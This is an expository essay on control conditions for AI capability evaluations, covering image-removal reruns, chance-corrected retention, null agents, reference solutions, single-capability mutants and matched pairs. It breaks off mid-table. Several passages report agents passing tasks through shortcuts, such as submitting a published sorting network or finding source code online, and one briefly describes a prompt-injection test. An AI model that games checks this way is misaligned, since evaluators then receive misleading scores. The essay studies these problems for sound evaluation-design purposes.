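# Control conditions in capability evaluations whose tasks may not require the capability

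## How a task can be passed without the capability it is meant to test

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI system has a particular ability, such as reading images or searching the web. The evaluator gives the system tasks that ought to require the ability and counts how many it passes. Researchers, companies and regulators treat the count as a measure of the ability, but it is one only if the system could not have passed the tasks some other way, and quite often it could. A model can answer a question about a photograph from the wording of the question, or answer a web-search question from what it retained in training. Control conditions help evaluators find out how often this happens.

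The *capability under test* is the ability that an evaluation is meant to measure. A *task* is a single item with a rule for deciding whether the system passed, such as a question with a known answer or a faulty program that must work after the system repairs it. A *task family* is a group of tasks with a common design, such as fifty questions that each ask for a value from a chart. The *score* is the percentage of tasks that the system passes. A *control condition* is a further run in which the evaluator changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, so that the change is the likely cause of any difference in the score. The evaluator might rerun the chart questions without the images, which is a *removal condition*, or add a *control task family*, a set of tasks whose makers know in advance whether each one requires the capability.

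In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. This is an old concern in the field, where researchers cannot observe a personality trait directly and have only noisy signs of it, such as questionnaire answers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) takes the concept from a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to benchmarks, which are published sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. It describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The paper reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks, and 53.4% of them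 offered evidence that the benchmark measured its phenomenon.

A benchmark's name can be misleading about which abilities it requires. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) studied ten abilities in a small open model. For each ability, they found the roughly 1% of weights in certain layers that mattered most, set those weights to zero, and measured how far the model's benchmark scores fell. Scores on the maths benchmark GSM8K fell most when they removed the weights for recalling stored knowledge and for following how the entities in a passage relate to one another. Removing the weights for quantitative reasoning had only a moderate effect. These results are only suggestive, because they depend on how well the researchers' own test questions pick out each ability. Whether each task requires the capability is one part of construct validity, and control conditions can test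 it directly. Other parts include whether the tasks resemble real work and whether they span the whole phenomenon.

### Required tasks

A *required task* is a task that a given system, in a given setup, passes no more often than chance when the capability under test is unavailable. Chance is the pass rate of blind guessing, which is 25% for a question with four options and near zero when the system has to write out the answer itself. To test whether a task requires sight, an evaluator can withhold the picture, which has the same effect on the task as switching off the model's ability to see. If a model passes a question 60% of the time without the picture and 95% of the time with it, the picture helps, but the question is not a required task.

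A model can sometimes answer a question that comes with an image without using the image. *KMMMU* (2026), which presents a benchmark of Korean-language questions with images, reports that Gemini-3-Flash scored 45.15% with the images and 20.43% on the text alone. The researchers also read the 60 questions that GPT-5-Mini had answered correctly from text, and found that a fair number had enough clues in their wording or structure for the model to answer without the image.

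Whether a task requires a capability can depend on the system being tested, because models differ in what they know. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) describes a test of two models on the same 3,869 questions without retrieval, so that they could answer correctly only from memory. DeepSeek matched the reference answer exactly on 36.65% of the questions and Qwen3-32B on 18.58%. The researchers therefore chose Qwen3-32B to write the answers in their search experiments, reasoning that its correct answers would depend on the evidence the search supplied. This is mostly right, but Qwen3-32B needed no search for nearly a fifth of the questions.

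A headline score shows little of this. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-research questions, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions with every tool removed and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%, according to *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), counting a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. With search, they reached 73.0% and 69.8%, gains of 28.5 and 49.4 points. Those totals suggest that the two models search about equally well, although MiniMax could answer more than twice as many questions without searching. Questions that once needed a search also stop needing one as developers train newer models on newer text. *LiveBrowseComp* offers 335 replacement questions, each of which depends on a fact less than 90 days old when the question was written, and no model reached 2% on these without tools. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), another benchmark of fresh knowledge, reports less than 11%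 without tools and less than 50% with them, so most of the successes there also came from searching.

A task's setup can also remove the need for the capity it is meant to test. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score supports a claim about a capability only while the whole protocol keeps that capability necessary for success. They define the protocol as everything the agent can inspect, the tools it can call, the feedback it gets, and the procedure that scores its behaviour. In one of their cases, a task asked an agent to discover a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any input in order. The task pointed to an optimal network of 60 comparators that was already public, so the agent did not need to discover one. It submitted the published design and received full marks, and its log contained no search for a design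 of its own.

The wording of the prompt can also affect whether a task appears to require the capability. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) gave models questions about images without the images. The models did markedly better when the prompt did not mention the omission than when it told them there was no image and asked them to guess. A question that seems to require the image under the second prompt can therefore be answerable without it under the first.

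### Four absences behind one score

The capability under test can play no part in a result for four reasons: the task does not require it, the need for it never arose during the run, the setup failed to supply it, or the system lacks it. These problems need quite different fixes, and a score does not show which one occurred.

Exam questions with pictures are the clearest example of tasks that can be passed without the capability they are meant to test. *VMMU* (2025), which tests models on Vietnamese questions, reports an average score of 51.47% with the visual evidence removed, compared with 25.92% for chance. The models answered correctly by ruling out options, knowing the subject and sometimes guessing luckily. Asadi and colleagues found the same pattern across six widely used image and video benchmarks, where four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy without the images.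 In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), however, removing the image lowered models' scores by 34 to 61 points even on the easiest wording of the questions, and the researchers found no sizeable group of questions that could be solved from the text alone.

An agent can also finish a run without reaching the situation meant to test it. A prompt-injection test, for example, measures whether an agent resists a hostile instruction hidden in something like an email. If the agent never opens the email, the attack fails without testing the agent's resistance, but a simple tally of failed attacks still counts the run in the agent's favour. Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as the Same Task?*, therefore record separately whether the hidden text appeared in the tool messages that reached the model.

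Sometimes the model may not receive the input it is supposed to be tested on. *SWE-PolyVision* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 92 software repairs in which each bug report comes with screenshots or other visual evidence. The paper points out that a request to a model can fail before the images are encoded, leave an image out, change the order, or pass on only a text placeholder. Wu, Sun and colleagues checked the runs that should have given the model its images directly, and records confirmed delivery for between 83.7% and 85.9% of the tasks, depending on the model. An evaluator who skips this check may not be able to detect the failure from the model's answers, because, as Asadi and colleagues observed, models tend to respond to a failed upload by describing an image that is not there.

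In the remaining case, the system really does lack the capability, or some part of it. *LiveBrowseComp* includes an experiment with a fixed library of documents, annotated to show which ones support the right answer. When a search returned one of these documents, the models used it within the next three rounds in only 24.7% to 32.2% of cases. The search tool had worked, so the failure lay with the models. A low score ought to reflect this kind of weakness, whereas the other three absences are defects of the test.

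When a model does no better with the input a task is meant to require, the task may not need that input or the model may lack the capability to use it. The missing gain alone is weak evidence of which is true. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, ran three models on MMStar, a benchmark whose makers had already removed questions that models could answer without the image. On 303 of its 1,500 questions (20.2%), the three models taken together were exactly as accurate without the image as with it. On 164 of those 303, every model was wrong both times, which fits a lack of capability or a faulty answer key at least as well as it fits a question that doesn't need the image. All three models were right without the image on only 26. Coincidence also accounts for much of the total, since 17.0% of questions still showed no gain when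 the researchers randomly shuffled the no-image results among the questions.

### Coverage and the mixture formula

*Coverage* is the share of intended tasks that ran validly and that the system could not pass without the capability under test. A run is invalid if, for example, the image never reached the system. A task that the system fails in a valid run because it lacks the capability still counts towards coverage, since the evaluation is meant to find such failures.

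*Silent shrinkage* is a fall in coverage that neither the reported score nor the reported task count reveals. It can happen with no change to the tasks, when a newer model can answer old search questions from memory. Faulty software can also cause it. Jeon (2026), in *Silent Success*, describes a release gate, an automatic check on new software, that reported a pass although some of its checks had not run. *Position* (2026), a paper on how evaluation scores lose their validity, describes a test program that recorded every script failure as a success because of a mismatch between two of its parts.

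Simple arithmetic shows why a healthy score is no protection. Let *w* be the share of required tasks among the tasks that count towards the score, *p* the pass rate on the required tasks, and *b* the pass rate on the rest. The score *S* is then a weighted average of the two pass rates:

S = w·p + (1 − w)·b

A hypothetical evaluation has 100 tasks, all of which run validly, so *w* equals coverage. The system passes half of the tasks that require the capability (p = 0.5) and 90% of the others (b = 0.9). Eighty tasks require the capability in one round of testing, and only 40 do in a later round.

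| Illustration | Required tasks | Passes on required tasks | Passes on the rest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier round | 80 | 40 | 18 | 58% |
| Later round | 40 | 20 | 54 | 74% |

The score has gone up by 16 points, but the system still passes exactly half of the tasks that require the capability, and the report still lists 100 tasks.

Rearranging the formula gives S = b − w·(b − p), which shows the direction of the error. If the system does better on the tasks that do not need the capability, the score rises as *w* falls. In the illustration, each task that stops requiring the capability adds 0.4 points, and the score would reach its maximum of 90% when no task required the capability. If the tasks that do not need the capability were harder, with *b* below *p*, the score would fall with *w* instead. If the two pass rates were equal, changing *w* would not affect the score.

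The formula has three unknowns, and the evaluator observes only *S*. In the illustration, a score of 74% comes from 40 tasks that require the capability and a pass rate of 0.5 on them. The score would be the same with 80 such tasks and a pass rate of 0.7 (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.74), which would be a real improvement in the capability. To tell the two cases apart, the evaluator needs a separate estimate of how many tasks still require the capability, or of the pass rate on tasks known to require it.

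## Rerunning the tasks with the capability removed

An evaluator can find out how many tasks still require the capability by running them again without it. In the illustration of 100 tasks, a score of 74% was consistent with either 40 or 80 tasks requiring the capability. Suppose that, without the capability, the system still passes 90% of the tasks that do not require it and never passes the others by guessing. It would then score 54% if 40 tasks require the capability and 18% if 80 do.

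Real reruns give less clear results, mostly because systems sometimes guess correctly and because removing a capability can make a system fail a task that never required it.

### Running the removal condition

The evaluator first decides what to remove: the image for a test of sight, the document for a test of reading, or the search tool for a test of web research. For a test of reasoning, it can be the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) presents PoVisLE, a benchmark of 2,366 questions about images that test knowledge of Polish culture and language, and reports scores for several models with and without a reasoning mode. Qwen3.5-397B scored 71.45% with it and 58.25% without it, so most of its score did not depend on written reasoning. Ministral-3-14B did slightly better without it, at 37.41% against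 33.51%.

There is usually more than one way to remove a capability, and the choice affects the result. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads images, on 601 geometry problems. The model solved 17.5% of them with the diagrams, 9.0% with each diagram replaced by a plain gray picture, and 6.8% with no picture at all. It therefore kept 51% of its score with the gray pictures and 39% with no pictures. Evaluators should choose the version of the control before seeing any results, and report their choice.

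When the capability is removed, everything else should stay the same, including the questions, the instructions, the model's settings and the scoring rule. Asadi and colleagues sent their models the same messages in both conditions and simply left out the images. On one microscopy benchmark, the model still received instructions to answer from the microscopy image and select exactly one option. The one setting they had to change was GPT-5's reasoning effort, which was high with the images and medium without them, because high effort sometimes led to endless output. They found no significant difference between the two settings on the datasets where they compared them, but a report of a control should still mention such a change.

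Removing a tool takes more care than removing an image, because a system's instructions often refer to its tools. If the instructions still say to search the web after the search tool is gone, the system may spend its whole run making failed calls. Its low score would then reflect both the confusing prompt and the loss of the tool.

After the rerun, the evaluator compares the two results for each task. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions about images correctly with the images and 60 without them.

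| Illustration: 100 yes/no questions | Right without the image | Wrong without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the image | 50 | 30 |
| Wrong with the image | 10 | 10 |

Fewer than 50 of the questions may be answerable without the image. Suppose the system can answer 20 questions from their wording and another 40 only by looking at the image, and guesses whenever it does not know. On average, this produces exactly the table above. In this case, only 20 of the 50 questions can be answered without the image, and the system got each of the other 30 right through at least one lucky guess.

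Repeated runs help separate knowledge from luck. Ye and colleagues checked a set of training questions by having the model answer each one 16 times with its image and 16 times without, then comparing the success rates. A model that guesses afresh each time will get a yes/no question right in about eight of 16 attempts, so 16 correct answers without the image would be strong evidence that the model does not need it. Repetition is less useful if the model always makes the same guess, because one lucky guess can then produce 16 correct answers.

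### Retention and the correction for chance

Let *N* be the normal score, *R* the score in the removal condition, and *c* the score that blind guessing would earn. There are three common ways to compare *N* with *R*:

- The difference in score is N − R.
- Retention is R / N.
- Chance-corrected retention is (R − c) / (N − c).

In the yes/no illustration, *N* is 80%, *R* is 60% and *c* is 50%. The difference is 20 points, and retention is 60/80, or 75%. Corrected retention is (60 − 50)/(80 − 50), or 33%.

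The correction assumes that a system either knows an answer or guesses blindly. If it knows a share *k* of the answers, its score is k + (1 − k)·c, so *k* = (score − c)/(1 − c). The system in the illustration knows 60% of the answers with the images and 20% without them, so the corrected figure is 20/60, or 33%. The uncorrected figure of 75% understates the importance of the images, since two thirds of what the system knew came from them.

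Retention and coverage are different measures. In the illustration, 80 of the 100 questions are required tasks, because the system can only guess at them without the image. The 40 of these that it cannot answer even with the image count towards coverage but add nothing to the above-chance score from which corrected retention is calculated. A corrected retention of 33% therefore doesn't mean that a third of the tasks do not require the capability.

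The difference in score can mislead when systems start from different levels. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* includes a set of hard questions that a model wrote from the images alone. When the researchers withheld the images, Qwen3.5-9B's score on these questions fell from 42.0% to 3.9%, and Phi-4 Multimodal's fell from 10.0% to 3.0%. Qwen lost 38.1 points and Phi-4 lost only 7.0, but Phi-4 could have lost at most 10. Phi-4 retained 30% of its score, while Qwen retained 9%. Most of these questions ask for a written answer, so chance accuracy is close to zero and correcting for it would change little.

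The correction changes retention a great deal for yes/no questions. On the yes/no part of PoVisLE, Qwen3.5-397B in its reasoning mode scored 83.89% with the images and 54.20% without them, so its retention is 65% before the correction and 12% after it.

Ye and colleagues used corrected retention in what they call a visual-necessity audit. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-3B on seven benchmarks with and without images. They took chance as the average of one divided by the number of options, and set it to zero for questions with written answers. The table gives results for five of the benchmarks.

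| Benchmark and answer format | With images | Without images | Chance | Retention | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK, multiple choice | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 83% | 27% |
| MathVerse, multiple choice | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 85% | 66% |
| MathVerse, written answers | 5.5% | 1.9% | 0% | 34% | 34% |
| MMVP, two options | 66.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 76% | 0% |
| MMStar, multiple choice | 55.4% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 47% | −3% |
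| MathVista, multiple choice | 72.5% | 51.2% | 33.2% | 71% | 46% |
| MathVista, written answers | 50.4% | 11.5% | 0% | 23% | 23% |

Before correcting for chance, the share of its score that the model keeps without the images is almost the same on BLINK and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. After the correction, it keeps only about a quarter of its above-chance score on BLINK, but two thirds on MathVerse. On MMVP, the model did no better than chance without the images, even though the uncorrected share is 76%.

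The correction removes only the benefit of blind guessing. If a system can rule out two of four options as implausible, it will be right half the time without the image, and the formula counts the extra 25 points as retained ability. This may partly explain why the model kept 46% on MathVista's multiple-choice questions and 23% on its written ones, although the questions also differ. Kołos and colleagues tested the influence of the options on PoVisLE's multiple-choice items by removing the question but keeping the image and options. Six leading model configurations still chose the right answer 40% to 56% of the time, only 5 to 17 points below their normal scores. Some of these items evidently need the image but not the question, which a rerun without images would not reveal.

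Corrected retention also has wide margins of error, because subtracting chance leaves a smaller number to divide by. Ye and colleagues give a 95% interval of 9% to 45% for BLINK, which has 1,901 questions, and of −42% to 34% for MMVP, which has 300. The ratio is useless when the normal score is barely above chance. Another model, InternVL3-9B, beat chance by 2.6 points on a set of multiple-choice questions, and its corrected retention was −244%, with an interval from about −1,800% to 650%. Gemma-3 scored 13.5% on the same questions with the images, well below the chance level of 26.8%, so its ratio is undefined. Such a low score suggests that many of its answers were unusable, perhaps because they were in the wrong format.

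The choice of *c* can change the result substantially. On HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 59.8% with images and 47.5% without. Ye and colleagues report a corrected retention of 79% when the answers are treated as free text, with a chance level of zero, and −26% when the chance level is 50%. For yes/no questions, 50% seems the better choice.

PoVisLE raises a subtler version of the same problem. The model answers each multiple-choice question once for every rotation of its options and gets credit only if it is right every time. With four options, a model that guesses independently each time would succeed with probability (1/4)⁴, or about 0.4%, and the benchmark's stated chance level is 0.38%. Qwen3.5-397B scored 65.94% with images and 29.08% without, which gives a corrected retention of 44% at that chance level. However, a model that guesses might choose the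 same answer wherever it appears in the list, and it would then get about a quarter of the questions right by luck. With chance at 25%, corrected retention falls to 10%. The true figure could lie anywhere between 10% and 44%, depending on how consistently the model guesses.

### Image-free scores of leading models

Asadi and colleagues found average retention of 70–80% when they tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-3-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Pro on six benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks were general. MMMU-Pro has questions from academic subjects, and Video-MMMU and Video-MME use videos. The others were VQA-RAD for radiology, MicroVQA for microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM for expert medical knowledge. Average retention on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

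These figures are not corrected for chance, which matters for most of the benchmarks and especially for VQA-RAD. All 430 questions the researchers took from it have yes/no answers, so a model with no information would get about half of them right. High retention on VQA-RAD is therefore weak evidence that a model can answer radiology questions from their wording.

GPT-5.1 answered 456 of 1,042 MicroVQA questions correctly without the images, or 43.8%, and scored 61.5% with them, so its uncorrected retention is 71%. The correction for chance depends on how many options the questions have. Asadi and colleagues describe them as multiple choice with options A to E, which implies a chance level of 20%. Corrected retention is then (43.8 − 20)/(61.5 − 20), or 57%. If some of the questions have only four options, chance is a little higher, and if all of them did, corrected retention would be 51%.

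The paper gives similar counts for other models and benchmarks, so the same calculation can be done for them. The table uses a chance level of 20% for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, and 25% for MMMU-Pro, whose questions have four options according to the paper.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Retention | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
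| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

The main finding still holds after the correction, but it is weaker. Without the images, GPT-5.1 kept roughly half of its above-chance score, and Gemini-3-Pro kept between a quarter and a third. Models that did better with the images here kept a smaller share of their score without them, so retention depends on the model as well as the benchmark.

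The counts also conflict with Asadi and colleagues' claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy that images added. If that were true, retention would be above 50% in every case, but calculated from the counts, Gemini-3-Pro's retention is 47% on MicroVQA and 49% on MedXpertQA-MM. The counts come from the part of the paper about cleaning benchmarks, which may have used separate runs, so random variation or different settings could explain the conflict.

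### The wording of the control

Many evaluators tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess, which can make the control weaker than removing the image silently. Asadi and colleagues compared the two methods using GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. In the guessing version, they told the model that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess and give its reason. Accuracy was lower than with silent removal on all three benchmarks. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, silent removal gave the higher score in 23 and the guessing instruction in five, and the scores were equal in two.

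The researchers think the model reasons cautiously from the text of the question when it is told the image is missing. When it isn't told, they think it behaves as though it had seen an image and uses patterns in the benchmark that it would otherwise not use. They acknowledge that they inferred this explanation from the scores. The added instruction also asked for a reason as well as a guess, so the two conditions differed in more than whether the model was told about the missing image.

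Removing the capability without telling the model is usually a better control than announcing the removal. Nobody tells the model to be cautious about its evidence during a normal test, so the unannounced version is closer to the conditions under which it got its original score.

Without images, Gemini-3-Pro did better on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the instructions named the benchmark, perhaps because the name helped it recall similar questions from its training data. The main experiment named the benchmark in both conditions. An evaluator whose normal test includes the name should keep it in the rerun, since removing it would also remove a shortcut that the model could use in the normal test.

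A weakness of silent removal is that a model may notice the omission and decline to answer. A scoring program will mark the refusal as wrong, even if the model could have answered from the text. On PoVisLE's multiple-choice questions without images, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 4.35%, while GPT-5.4 scored 23.95%. Claude may have known less, guessed less consistently between rotations, or refused more often. Counting refusals separately would show whether they explain the gap.

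### A control trained to find shortcuts

Prompting reveals only the shortcuts that a model can already use, so Asadi and colleagues also trained a model to find shortcuts. They chose Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images. They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, but left out the X-rays. Then they tested it on questions that were not in the training data.

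The text-only model scored higher than all the leading image-reading models in the comparison, and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that resembled those of a model that had seen the X-rays. The original Qwen model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the questions before this training. The text-only model must have learned patterns in how the questions and options were written, as well as which findings are common.

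Training a model on the question text alone is a stronger control than a rerun, because the trained model can find patterns that no person would notice and that an untrained model would not use. It also supports a slightly different conclusion, which is that the text of ReXVQA contains enough information for a high score. It does not show that any particular image-reading model uses that information. A model that has never seen ReXVQA may need the image to answer a question, but no longer need it after training on 100,000 similar questions. For an evaluator, the trained control is best seen as a warning about what future models might do, particularly if the training questions are public.

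### Removing part of the model

Evaluators can't remove some abilities by taking away an input. Deleting the arithmetic from a word problem, for example, makes it a different problem. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim and colleagues instead disabled the model weights that mattered most to each ability, which they identified with 2,000 multiple-choice questions per ability.

Their measure, the Ability Impact Score, is the fall in the score divided by the margin between the normal score and chance:

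Impact = (N − R) / (N − c) = 1 − corrected retention

An impact of 0% means that the model did just as well without the weights, and an impact of 100% means that it fell to chance. Most of the impacts were small. On the maths benchmark GSM8K, removing the weights for quantitative reasoning lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 74.2%, an impact of 4%. The paper's main results list 6% for the same capability and benchmark, a minor, unexplained discrepancy. The largest impact on GSM8K was 9%, from removing the weights for stored knowledge. The largest on any benchmark was 33%, from removing the weights linked to relationships between entities on the programming test HumanEval. A few impacts were slightly negative, meaning that the model did better without the weights.

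The model may still have been able to do much of the same reasoning with the remaining weights, so we can't conclude from the 4% that GSM8K hardly requires quantitative reasoning. Withholding an image certainly removes the information, but disabling about 1% of the weights in some layers may not remove the ability. Researchers could check this by giving the altered model new questions that test only quantitative reasoning. If it still answers most of them correctly, the ability has not been removed.

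The researchers also tried a more drastic version, in which they removed the same percentage of weights from the whole model, including the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another. GSM8K accuracy fell to 9.0%, but the model had lost more than its arithmetic. One test question asked how many minutes an office worker walks in a week if she takes a five-minute walk every hour. The intact model gave the right answer, 200. After the milder removal, the model reasoned fluently to a wrong answer of 12,000. After the drastic one, it produced an endless string of multiplications and divisions and never answered. Accuracy on a test of factual questions also fell, from 17.9% to 1.6%, even though the researchers had selected the removed weights for quantitative reasoning. Kim and colleagues concluded that damage to the attention layers destroyed far more than the ability in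 question, and used the milder version for their main results.

### Reading the result in both directions

Success after the capability is removed is usually stronger evidence than failure, because a task that a system can still pass without the capability does not require it. The main exception is when the removal is incomplete, for example when a caption describes the missing image or when some weights survive, as in *Benchmark Profiling*.

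If a system fails with the capability removed, the tasks may really require the capability, or the control may have been too weak to bring out a shortcut that the system would use in a normal test. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* found that accuracy without images fell to between 1% and 9%, and concluded that its questions cannot be answered from text. But the researchers ran this control on only six fairly small open models, leaving out the proprietary ones partly to save money. Larger models know more and may recognise more of the questions, so the result does not establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed the images.

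A system can also fail because removing the capability disrupts the run. A missing file may crash the test program, and a missing tool may trap an agent in a loop. In the later round of the 100-task illustration, where 40 tasks require the capability, the system should score 54% without it. If the removal also crashes half of the runs, the system will score only 27%, and the evaluator will calculate that 70 tasks require the capability. A disruptive removal therefore leads the evaluator to overestimate coverage, as a weak control does.

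Even a large, clear fall in the score can mislead a researcher who wants to know whether a newer model has improved at the capability. Ye and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems by rewarding correct answers. Some copies trained with the real diagrams and others with gray pictures. On a test with real diagrams, the first group gained 23.8 points and the second gained 12.5. Neither group gained more than 4 points when the test had no images. That result alone would suggest that the models had improved at reading diagrams, but training without diagrams produced about half of the improvement. Removing the images from the test shows whether the answers depend on them, but a researcher also has to remove them from the training to find out whether the model learned to see better.

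The risk of disruption is easier to control. The evaluator can apply the same removal to tasks that certainly do not need the capability, for example by adding ordinary text questions to an image test and processing them in the same way. If the score on those tasks falls too, the removal has broken something besides the capability under test.

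## Building task families whose requirements are known

An evaluator can withhold an image or disconnect a search tool, but tests of planning, or of whether an agent notices that a request is impossible, have no single input to remove. For these abilities, the evaluator can change the tasks instead of the system by building a control task family. This is a set of tasks designed so that the evaluator knows how a system without the capability should perform on each one.

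Control families also help explain failures. A system may fail a task even with the capability, as all three models did on 164 questions in Degtiarev and colleagues' audit of MMStar. Rerunning such a task without the capability reveals little.

In a laboratory test for bacteria, pure water is a *negative control* because it should test negative, and a sample with added bacteria is a *positive control* because it should test positive. If the water tests positive, the scientist cannot trust the test's positive results. If the sample with bacteria tests negative, the negative results are suspect. In a capability evaluation, a negative control is a solver that should fail a task, and a positive control is one that should pass it. The solver can be an AI system, a person or a short program.

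Evaluators can use four main designs:

| Control | Expected result | What a different result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that does nothing | It fails | The checker gives credit for no work, or the task starts out already solved |
| A reference solution | It passes | The solution is wrong, the environment is broken, or the checker rejects correct work |
| A solver that lacks exactly one capability | It fails | The task does not require that capability, or the checker overlooks its absence |
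| Two tasks that differ only in whether they need the capability | A system without the capability passes only the task that does not need it | If it passes both, neither task requires the capability; if it fails both, something else is stopping it |

### Null agents and reference solutions

A *null agent* does nothing or submits an empty answer. It should fail, but it may pass if the checker is faulty or the task begins in a state that already meets the goal. Suppose an agent has to repair a program, and the checker only confirms that the program starts. If the broken program already starts, the null agent passes.

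A *reference solution* is a correct answer from the task's author. The evaluator runs it in the same environment as the AI system and scores it with the same checker. If it fails, AI systems' failures on that task are not evidence about their abilities until someone finds the fault.

These two checks are easy to run and catch many defects, but they do not establish that a task requires the capability under test. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write new tasks for agents, to find out where the agents fail. Before admitting a task, they ran a reference solution and a null agent, then had a separate session of the model review the instructions and the checker. Rejected tasks went back to the model for another attempt, so one task could account for several of the 1,451 building rounds.

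The null agent and the reference solution exposed faults in 349 rounds, and the reviewer rejected 638 of the remaining 1,102. In 565 rounds, the reviewer found a shortcut that would earn credit without the intended work. The null and reference runs had not tried any of these shortcuts, because a null agent attempts nothing and a reference solution does the work properly. The reviewer also found that the checker did not test what the instructions asked for in 323 rounds, and that it enforced a rule the instructions never mentioned in 255.

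Shortcuts turned up in about half of the rounds that had passed both controls. Some of these shortcuts may not have worked, since the reviewer could only read the files and could not try them. The reviewer also missed some defects. When the researchers checked 20 environments by hand, six had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. A model wrote all of these tasks, and human authors might leave fewer shortcuts.

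In one case, the model turned a question about which scientist first predicted thinking machines into an unrelated code-editing task. With a matching checker and reference solution, the new task could have passed both checks even though it tested a different ability.

An evaluator can search for shortcuts more actively by telling an agent to pass the task by any route it can find. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, analysed the records of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The records include 4,668 such runs, along with 1,605 reference runs and 1,309 null runs. An agent that uses a shortcut proves that it exists, whereas a reviewer who suspects one may be wrong. If the agent finds no shortcut, that is weaker evidence that none exists, because a more capable agent might still find one.

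### Solvers that lack one capability

A null agent gets everything wrong, so a checker can easily reject it. A tougher control is a solver that does everything right except use the capability the task is meant to require. To test whether a research task needs a web search, for example, an evaluator can write a script that follows the reference solution but uses a fixed guess in place of the fact it would have looked up. If the script passes, either the task does not require the search or the checker does not detect the wrong fact.

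This control resembles a removal condition, but the evaluator knows exactly what the script can do. A model without a search tool may still recall a fact that the script does not contain. However, the script will never use a shortcut its author did not think of, so it makes sense to use both controls.

*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge et al., 2026) uses solvers of this kind, called single-capability mutants, to check 72 programming tasks. In each task, an agent must add a rule to a video game's code. In one of them, a character must climb steps up to a certain height from any direction, without treating taller obstacles as steps. The agent can try its code on a public example in which the character approaches a step from one side. In a scored scenario, the character comes from the other side, and a wall farther along is too tall to climb. A mutant that could climb only from the original side would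 pass the public example and fail the scored scenario.

In GameLogicBench, a capability is something the game code does, such as climbing from either side, rather than an ability of the AI system that writes the code. A mutant's failure shows that the checker detects the missing behaviour, but it doesn't show which abilities an agent needs to implement it.

Each task also has a *behaviour-preserving control*, a second correct solution that works differently inside but behaves the same way in the game. The checker must accept both this and the reference solution. A checker that rejected the control would be testing for the task author's method, and would fail capable systems that used another. Che and colleagues also dropped any rule that an agent could implement straight from the description, because doing so would not require reasoning about how the game behaves as it runs. Of about 200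 ideas, 122 got through construction, these checks and a review by an AI agent, and human reviewers admitted 72.

To find out how much the mutants contributed, the researchers ran them against the original checkers for 36 tasks, which were written before the mutants. Of 666 mutants, 127 (19%) passed these checkers, exposing 24 missing checks in 19 of the tasks. But when the researchers added the missing checks, only three results from real agents changed from a pass to a fail. They tested nine models in two agent setups, which makes 648 results if every model tried every task in both. The agents rarely made the mistakes that the original checkers missed. Such gaps could matter more if developers train agents on the same checkers, because the training would reward any behaviour that passes.

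Mutants can also show how much a simpler checker would miss. A game can break a rule along the way and still end in a valid state, so the full checker inspects every step of the simulation. When Che and colleagues inspected only the final state, 236 of the 666 mutants passed, and agents' solve rates rose by 8.9 points on average. When they used only the public example, 508 mutants passed and solve rates rose by 58.1 points.

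Mutants cannot reveal a shortcut that comes from the setup. GameLogicBench normally blocks internet access. When the researchers allowed it on the tasks set in larger, mostly public projects, agents in four of five configurations found the original source code online, and all four solved more of those tasks than without access. The mutants would still have failed, but the agents no longer had to write all of the code themselves.

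### Matched pairs

A *matched pair* is two tasks that are as similar as possible, except that only one requires the capability. Suppose the capability is reading charts, and the evaluator invents sales figures for a shop.

| Illustration | Chart version | Text version |
|---|---|---|
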